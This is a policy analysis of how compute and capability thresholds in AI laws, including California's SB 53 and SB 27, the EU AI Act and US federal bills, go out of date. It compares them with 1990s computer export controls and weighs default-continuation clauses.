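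Leaving the decision to the Legislature gives companies another chance to lobby, in public, before the law reaches new developers, and protects them from a sudden change by a single official. It is also slower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that SB 53 was meant to implement, addressed that problem. It accepted thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advised policymakers to build in ways of revising both the numbers and the measures behind them. SB 53's annual recommendation follows that advice only weakly.

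### The first recommendations

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. California keeps a register of reports that agencies owe to the Legislature. Its entry for these recommendations, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date for every year from 2027 to 2039. In August 2026 the entry showed no report as filed, but none was due yet.

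Other parts of the state government moved sooner. On 18 November 2026 the governor released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency and a group of outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals for baseline state standards, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. These proposals concern what developers must do and do not replace the Department of Technology's duty to advise on who counts as a developer. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on them from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

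### The California bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, less than four weeks before the department's advice was due, legislators introduced two bills that would use a lower threshold than SB 53.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that goes through the bills provision by provision, it would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says the bill would also change the test for a large developer from $500 million in revenue to more than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development. A company that spends heavily before it earns much would then face the stricter duties sooner.

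Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that analyzed SB 53, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor of AB 1. In 2025, the Attorney General's office lost its power to redefine the law's scope, and it is now asking the Legislature to redefine it. If AB 1 passes, legislators will have used the procedure SB 53 left them without waiting for the department. If it fails, the threshold will remain 10^26.

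Lowering the number will meet the objection that a line drawn too broadly subjects fairly harmless models to unnecessary regulation. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, gives this warning, though it also argues that the legal definition should move with the technology. As developers use more computing, a fixed figure of 10^25 will cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. AB 1's spending test would exempt small companies from the strongest duties, but some requirements would apply to every frontier developer.

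SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, also uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. It would limit the share of computing that the largest developers may devote to frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), these limits would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over 12 months and trained at least one model above that threshold. Legislators have not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

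Starting in July 2027, SB 27 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety work. As Lifland and colleagues describe them, these powers apply to the limits on developers the bill already covers, not to the 10^25 threshold that determines which developers are covered. The office could then tighten the rules quickly while the threshold stayed where the Legislature had set it.

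That division worries Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. A developer could do its research with models trained on slightly less than 10^25 operations, and neither the cap nor the wait would apply. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. Their objection applies to any law that lets a regulator adjust the duties but not the definition, since a company can avoid a strict duty by staying below an old threshold.

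The bill's limits are meant to start on 1 April 2027. To meet that date, legislators would need to pass it as an urgent measure, with a two-thirds vote in each house, because an ordinary bill would not take effect until the following January. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the new session begins in earnest on 4 January.

### New York and Illinois

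New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring both. It describes the decision about which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. SB 53 looks at revenue instead, so the two laws could cover different companies. The New York bill could also count a model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The bill could therefore cover some models far below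 10^26 operations. New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. After Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum said a central question was whether New York would amend the act to align more closely with California's law.

If a state sets its threshold in statute and gives no one else the power to change it, the threshold stays in force until the legislature amends it. Three states with similar laws must then each amend them to keep their thresholds the same. If California lowers its threshold to 10^25 operations and another state stays at 10^26, a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations will have duties in California but not in the other state.

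The consequences depend on what the laws require. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Under such a law, an outdated threshold mainly affects which companies must publish their plans and report incidents. An outdated threshold would matter more under SB 27, where it determines whose research the state restricts.

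### The AI Act's presumption

The EU's AI Act gives its threshold a weaker legal effect. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks. A model belongs in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

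Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and its developer has no opportunity to show that it is harmless.

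The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A designated developer can ask the Commission to reassess the decision after six months.

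Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It sets no deadline or review schedule. If the Commission does nothing, the threshold remains 10^25 floating-point operations, as it has since the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use the same figure.

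A member state would find it hard to force a change in court. Sweden won its case over endocrine disruptors because the law set a fixed date. Here the obligation depends on whether an update is necessary, and the Commission would argue that this is for it to decide. The member state would have to show that the threshold had become so plainly wrong that no reasonable Commission could keep it.

Two procedures reduce the harm from an outdated threshold. The Commission can designate dangerous models individually if the threshold is too high, and developers can try to rebut the presumption if it is too low. Both take staff and time for every model, and it is harder for a developer to predict a designation than to count operations. Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act also relied on case-by-case decisions, but gave them to the states. Under the AI Act, the Commission both updates the threshold and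 designates models, so if it is too busy to update the threshold, it may also be too busy to designate models.

### Congress

Federal bills have mostly left the final decision on changing a threshold to Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so approving a new definition would be about as hard as passing a law.

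Under the EU procedure, a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas a new definition under the 2025 bill would fail unless both houses acted. Two laws could therefore give an agency the same power to propose a number, but the number could change far more often under one than the other.

An earlier bill recorded in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) resembled SB 53. It set its threshold at 10^26 operations and would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes at least every two years. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

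The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan's office published in July 2026, also sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the total includes any later substantial modification of the model. In November, Trahan outlined a revised version with a federal minimum standard for AI legislation, according to Hashim and colleagues. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless members reintroduce them. If a later version became law with the 10^26 threshold, it would affect California, whose Department of Technology is instructed to align its advice with federal definitions.

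### How the thresholds compare

| Law or bill | Figure | Who updates it | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | 1 January 2027, then yearly | Original definition continues under an express clause; after a first update, the agency's latest figure continues |
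| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department | None | Interim figures continue while the order lasts |
| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | 1 January 2027, then yearly, for the advice only | 10^26 continues |
| AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | Presumption above 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None | 10^25 continues, and the Commission can designate individual models |
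| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (lapsed) | 10^26 | Congress, on the Commerce Secretary's advice | At least every two years, for the advice only | 10^26 continues |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed 2025) | 10^26 | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | None | 10^26 continues |

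## How fast does a fixed AI threshold go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold comes to cover too many models while missing some that it was meant to catch. Developers train larger models every year, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing, so a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators can fall below the threshold. Both changes are large within two or three years, and a quarter of federal rulemakings take longer than that.

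### More models cross the number

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10^25, was the best-known model above it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has since listed 33 publicly disclosed models that probably reached the threshold by mid-2025, and could not rule out 22 others. Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch calls speculative.

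Outsiders can't count these models exactly, because developers publish less and less about training. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. For many of the rest, it worked backward from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 cover the years after 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the research group GovAI, starts from 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch had found. In its median forecast, the count nearly doubles in 2025 and grows by 71% in 2026, to about 77 models, then by 52% in 2027 and 41% in 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) focuses on 10^26 and assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year.

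| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | About 77 | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| Forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (up to 148) |
| Forecast for 2030 | | 235 (range 61 to 528) |

The 2028 figures come from GovAI's forecast and the 2030 figures from Epoch's. If Epoch's count grew steadily between its figures, it would be near 120 at the end of 2028, which is above the median of GovAI's forecast but within that forecast's range. Epoch counts only "notable" models and treats later versions of the same base model as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more. Even in Epoch's conservative scenario, where investment stops growing after the data centers now under construction, the number of models above 10^26 rises about sixfold between 2027 and 2030.

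A regulator with a small staff can't examine hundreds of models closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises the EU to review the threshold twice a year and to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26, because 10^25 already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If Epoch's median forecast is right, 10^26 will cover about 30 models at the start of 2027, exceeding the study's target less than two years after it recommended that figure.

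Erben and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one-tenth. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3 came out in February 2025, it would now use about 7 × 10^27 operations, and the threshold would be about seven times California's. The Commission has not adopted either idea. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

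### The same ability takes less computing

Developers can improve a model without using more computing power by using better training data, model designs or training methods. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "effective compute", a measure that accounts for these gains. If training becomes twice as efficient, 10^26 operations have the same effect as 2 × 10^26 did before, but the laws count only the number of operations.

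The rate at which efficiency improves is hard to measure because researchers would have to train many large models in slightly different ways, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months. Because that estimate is secondhand and the range is wide, it is better to work out the consequences for the whole range than to rely on one rate.

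If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

At any of these rates, a developer could match the first model after a year using well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the same capability falls below the EU's threshold after about two years and one month. These are average gains, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

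Larger training runs and more efficient training call for opposite changes to the threshold. A legislature that wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the number as training runs grow. If it wants to cover every model above a certain level of ability, it should lower the number as efficiency improves. Starting from 10^26, three years of growth at 4.6-fold a year would raise the threshold to 9.7 × 10^27, while three years of threefold annual efficiency gains would lower it to 3.7 × 10^24. The two results differ by a factor of about 2,600, and an agency told only to keep the threshold "up to date" would not know whether to raise or lower it.

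Erben and colleagues give two more reasons for raising the threshold. Regulators can assess only so many models, and a dangerous ability may become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance because other AI systems help defend against it.

### Computing that the count misses

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, most of a model's ability came from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers now spend more on later stages, such as further training on problems where the model can check its own answers. SB 53 and the AI Act both include later training in the total, so the main difficulty is measuring it. Erben and colleagues would count all computing that directly changes the finished model's internal settings, with specific exclusions, but they found no standard way to measure it. It is also unclear when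 an updated model becomes a new one. Epoch counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because the developer built R1 from V3.

Computing at the time of use is a larger gap, because training totals don't include it. Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they tend to do better when they have more room to do so. Erben and colleagues warn that this weakens the link between training compute and ability. For the same reason, Epoch could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores.

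ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how much one model's results can vary with no change in training compute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. On the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only its own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, it scored at least 98.4% at medium effort and above.

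The amount spent at the time of use doesn't predict the score either. On the standard setup, the run at medium effort cost $48,090. The run at maximum effort scored much higher but cost $26,098, because the model needed fewer moves when it thought harder about each one. A law that added computing at the time of use to the total would therefore have ranked the weaker result higher.

### Would a capability threshold last longer?

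A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid the problem of efficiency gains, since it would apply however the developer reached that capability. But scores on capability tests are rising very fast, and the tests become less useful over time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. An average federal rulemaking takes about 18 months by one estimate, enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work,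 by the time an agency finished a rule it proposed today.

METR's estimate of the rate has changed within the year. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a slower rate for the period since 2023 and an even slower one for the whole record since 2019.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Increase in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, whole record | 196.5 days | About 7-fold |
| January 2026, since 2023 | About 131 days | About 18-fold |
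| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 32-fold |

The rate may change again as AI systems take over more of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An agency that based a threshold on such evidence would have trouble showing it to the public during the comment period.

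Independent checks support METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing more than its estimates for particular models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating METR's estimates of human working time as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Under a law with a 24-hour threshold, a model that METR measured right at the threshold could have a true horizon of anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours. The evidence is therefore good enough to show that a capability threshold will go out of date quickly, but too rough to settle whether a particular model has crossed it.

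Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A threshold that rose by a fixed multiple each year would be strict in some years and lenient in others.

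A test becomes less useful as models approach its limit. Most of METR's original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even its expanded set was nearly exhausted. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks. A statute that named the old tasks would have needed an amendment within a year, and one that let METR choose the tasks would have given a private organization control over who the law covers.

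Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), though it needed the adapted setup for the perfect score. If a legislature had set a 50% threshold in March, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed it in September, a third of the way through an average rulemaking.

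Progress extended beyond the largest companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a contest on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that anyone can run the winning systems offline.

A capability threshold would also have to specify the testing conditions. If the threshold were 50% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would be below it at medium effort on the standard setup and far above it on the adapted one. A developer that wanted to avoid the law's duties would report the lower score. The law could require the best result anyone can obtain from the model, but people often find better setups after a model's release, so an unchanged model's legal status could change.

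### Computer exports in the 1990s

The closest precedent is the US export control on fast computers, which set thresholds in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that MTOPS measures a computer's raw speed, not its actual performance on a given application. From January 1996, exporters needed a license to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users, in "Tier 3", a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

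In November 1997, Congress made the system slower to change. A new law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce or one of three other departments objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. The president could raise the notification level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after the president sent Congress a report justifying it.

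| New notification level (MTOPS) | Report to Congress | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | 26 February 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 20 March 2001 |

The Commerce Department said in its notice of the first increase (Federal Register, 1999) that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were so widely available that the government could no longer control them. The old level stayed in force for six more months. The Information Technology Industry Council (2000), a trade association, told the Senate that the late change and the waiting period had effectively stopped Apple and IBM from selling single-processor personal computers in some markets. Manufacturers were releasing improved computers about every three months. Senator Harry Reid, who wanted a shorter wait, said that microprocessor speeds had risen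 fivefold between 1998 and 1999, and that Congress took only 30 days to review sales of rockets and warships.

Supporters of the wait had a serious argument. At a 1999 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a defender of the law said that it had not shut down exports but only let the government review some of them for national security reasons. *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), the record of a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing that May, includes a similar concern from the chairman, Senator Fred Thompson, who asked at what point a shorter review would "effectively eliminate congressional oversight" of these decisions.

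GAO's testimony gave Congress reasons to want that oversight. In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000) testified that the government had raised its thresholds based on the chips manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, without waiting for actual sales, and had never explained which military uses it wanted to prevent. *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000) reports that both houses nevertheless voted to cut the 180-day wait to 60 days, by 415 to 8 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. The administration had asked for 30 days. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Federal Register, 2000) confirms that the 28,000 level still had to wait the full 180 days. The president announced the 85,000 level before the 28,000 level took effect, and the 28,000 level was replaced after 22 days in effect.

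The measure was still flawed after the wait was shortened. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), published in December, called the whole system "ineffective" because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster. Clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold, and none of the individual computers needed a license. Government experts and industry representatives also told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and left out other factors that affect speed, such as how quickly the computer retrieves data from memory.

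The export threshold therefore had both of the problems that now affect compute thresholds. It covered ordinary desktop computers that posed no threat, while a buyer with a military purpose could build a far more powerful system from uncontrolled parts. GAO also found that the government's justification for the 28,000 MTOPS level discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that speed. Regulators set the level slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS that the industry expected from widely available computers in early 2001, so they were following the market instead of deciding which speeds were dangerous.

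In January 2002 the president raised the threshold again, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and in *Export Controls* (2002) GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis. The threshold had started at 2,000 MTOPS in the 1997 law, so it had risen 95-fold in a little over four years.

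## Does a default-continuation clause suit AI thresholds?

A default-continuation clause suits a compute threshold as a minimum safeguard. It ensures that some number applies while an agency is late, but it does not keep that number accurate, and a compute threshold can lose much of its accuracy in two years. The clause suits a threshold based on test scores less well, because an old test may no longer distinguish one model from another.

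### The case for the clause

Supporters of a default-continuation clause can argue that having no threshold is worse than having an old one, that companies need notice, that a threshold the legislature chose is harder to attack in court, and that keeping it takes no administrative work. Experience with water, chemicals and finance supports the first claim well and the others with qualifications.

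Where a number decides who has duties, having no number is worse than having an outdated one. The old US arsenic limit was too weak, but a utility with 80 micrograms per liter still had to bring its water down to 50. If the limit had lapsed when EPA missed its 1989 deadline, that utility could have stopped treating its water. The EU's interim test for hormone-disrupting chemicals is a harder case because it apparently missed about four in five of the pesticides it should have caught. Even so, Parliament could veto a draft replacement without leaving the EU with no test. The main exception is a term already covered by a general rule. Shoppers managed without a legal definition of "gluten-free" partly because the ban on misleading labels still applied.

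A recent US export rule produced the kind of gap the clause is meant to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The rule absorbed part of a requirement, in effect since November 2023, that exporters get a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever the buyer operated.

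In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, and some exporters were unsure whether the old requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the confusion, which BIS addressed only at the end of May 2026, when it said that exporters still needed the license. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. FDD (2026), a think tank that wants stronger controls, took the 2026 statement as a sign that American firms had sold chips illegally in the meantime.

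BIS withdrew a new rule without making clear what happened to the old one. SB 1047's clause might have left a similar doubt, because it applied only if the agency had not yet adopted a regulation. A drafter can remove that doubt by providing that the old threshold returns if the agency suspends the new one or a court strikes it down.

The second claim, about notice, is sound because developers plan their computing budgets before training begins. BIS set some of its limits years ahead for the same reason, writing in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that a three-year roadmap would "give predictability to industry". Its published limits on how much computing power certain foreign data-center companies could install were scheduled to rise from 633 million units of processing performance in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The increase needed no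 further decision, but BIS stopped enforcing the rule after four months.

A default-continuation clause gives less notice than a schedule, because a late agency can replace the number at any time. A developer that starts a long training run under a threshold of 10^26 might finish it under a different one. Drafters can solve this problem by applying each new number only to models whose training starts some months after the agency publishes it.

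Third, Sylvester notes that fallback rules written by Congress avoid procedural challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, because no agency wrote them. Similarly, in 2022 the Department of Energy did not have to show that the 45-lumen-per-watt standard for light bulbs was economically justified. But this protection covers only the legislature's number. If an agency lowered an AI threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, a newly covered developer could sue with little to lose, since a victory would restore 10^26.

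The old number can still limit the damage from such a suit. Lipton's *Statutory Hammers* gives the example of the No Surprises Act of 2020, which protects patients from unexpected medical bills. The Act set a preliminary payment for health care providers and called for a process to settle disputes over it. Providers sued over the rules for that process and won several times in a Texas court, and the government is now writing rules again. Lipton argues that Congress could have made the preliminary payment binding unless dispute rules were in place. Lipton calls this a hammer, but it would work much like a default-continuation clause that also applies after the government loses in court.

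The fourth claim, that the clause needs no administration, is true on the day of the deadline. Nobody has to process applications, whereas states would have had to under section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act. But the work grows later if the threshold stays the same, since forecasts suggest roughly three to four times as many models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 as at the start of 2027.

### Three objections

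A default-continuation clause gives an agency less reason to meet its deadline than a hammer does, because the agency can be late without any visible consequence. EPA met nearly all of its early hazardous-waste deadlines that carried hammers. But a statute that says nothing about lateness creates no more urgency than the clause does. Dodd-Frank ordered regulators to write rules on executive pay within nine months of July 2010 and gave no default, and Lipton reports that they have never finished them. The clause changes little unless the threshold would otherwise expire, as in SB 1047.

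The clause also favors whoever prefers the old number. Sunscreen makers have benefited since 2020 because their existing filters stay legal while FDA considers stricter terms. Developers' interests are more divided over a compute threshold. A developer that can build a capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations benefits if the line stays at 10^26. A small company with an aging model at 2 × 10^26 would prefer a higher line. The largest developers would have duties under any likely number, so the number matters less to them.

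An update could also be worse than the old number. California legislators weakened SB 53 under industry pressure. An agency with power over the compute threshold would face similar pressure, and companies that want a higher number can usually afford more lobbyists than groups that want a lower one. Legislators who fear a weak update may prefer a late one, as did the environmental groups that agreed to wait until 2029 for a new nitrogen-oxides standard.

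The objection about speed is harder to answer. A microgram of arsenic was as toxic in 2001 as in 1942, so the old limit allowed the same danger throughout, even though scientists came to understand it better. But 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year. If training efficiency triples annually, a model trained with that many operations two years from now will be as capable as one trained today with nine times as many. A legislature that keeps the number for those two years lets the policy change, even if it thinks it has only postponed a decision.

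Frequent deadlines reduce this problem but do not solve it. Missing one annual update adds about a year of drift, which might be tolerable, but an agency can miss several in a row. A continuation clause for AI could therefore have a time limit. The old number might apply for the first year after a missed deadline, before a second fallback takes effect, such as a lower number or a power to designate individual models.

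### Lipton's hammers and Sylvester's lawsuits

Lipton wants AI laws to carry hammer clauses. Congress will be tempted to leave difficult decisions in AI and privacy legislation to agencies, and Lipton warns that without hammers this may be "closer to no regulation at all". Lipton bases this argument on the difference between the Dodd-Frank rules on mortgages and those on debit-card fees. Lipton suggests that legislators who cannot settle the details can do "rough justice" by agreeing on a single number and letting an agency change it.

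Lipton does not draft an AI clause, but the obvious one would lower the threshold. A statute might set it at 10^26 and lower it to 10^25 on 1 January 2027 unless the agency has issued a new number. Developers with models between the two figures would have the most to lose, and by then they would mostly be smaller companies or owners of older models. The largest developers would already be above 10^26, so the hammer would give them little reason to help the agency finish, and some might welcome duties for their smaller rivals.

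A hammer, meaning a consequence that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, would affect large companies if it applied to developers' duties. For example, every covered developer might have to hire an outside auditor until the agency updated the threshold. Large companies would then have a reason to want the update, but the audits would also burden developers for a delay they did not cause, and some might prefer the audits to a stricter threshold.

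Lipton acknowledges that hammers are blunt and that legislators will find it harder to agree on a strict default than to delegate. Sylvester adds that the default has to be unpleasant enough to make an agency act, but not so unpleasant that Congress would oppose letting it take effect. Sylvester's article opens with the REAL ID Act of 2005, under which federal agencies were to refuse noncompliant driver's licenses from May 2008. By the time Sylvester wrote, the government had repeatedly postponed that date, most recently to May 2025.

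Sylvester prefers ordinary deadlines, with courts ordering the agency to act whenever it misses one, as the Tenth Circuit does. Hammers, which are defaults that Congress writes to take effect if the agency misses its deadline, would avoid the lawsuits. But Sylvester worries that they lock in bad policy when an agency is late through no fault of its own. Congress delegates technical questions because it lacks expertise, so the default it writes may be poor, and legislators may not be able to agree on one.

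The last of these points is weaker for compute thresholds, since legislators have already agreed on 10^26 in several laws. The worry about bad policy also applies to a default-continuation clause, because such a clause too keeps a number that nobody has checked recently.

Lawsuits are too slow to be the main remedy here. In the US cases with court-ordered schedules, final rules came about three to four years after someone sued. If training efficiency triples each year, it improves 27-fold in three years and 81-fold in four. A court also needs a legal duty that it can enforce. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology only to give advice, so a judge could at most order the department to deliver its report.

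Legislators could make lawsuits more useful by letting anyone affected sue, requiring the court to order the agency to act once the plaintiff proves it missed the deadline, and limiting the time for the new rule to, say, six months. The old threshold would apply until the new rule replaced it, so Sylvester's approach can work alongside a default-continuation clause.

### A number that follows the frontier

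The AI Diffusion Rule used a threshold that could rise without any decision by the agency. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). The rule required a license to export the private weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that no existing model met that threshold in January 2025.

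BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, which let the threshold "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. The effective threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and the training compute of the most advanced published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license.

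Further training of an open model had its own moving threshold. BIS would control the resulting closed model only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. A quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, so both thresholds would have started to rise once an open model passed 10^26 operations.

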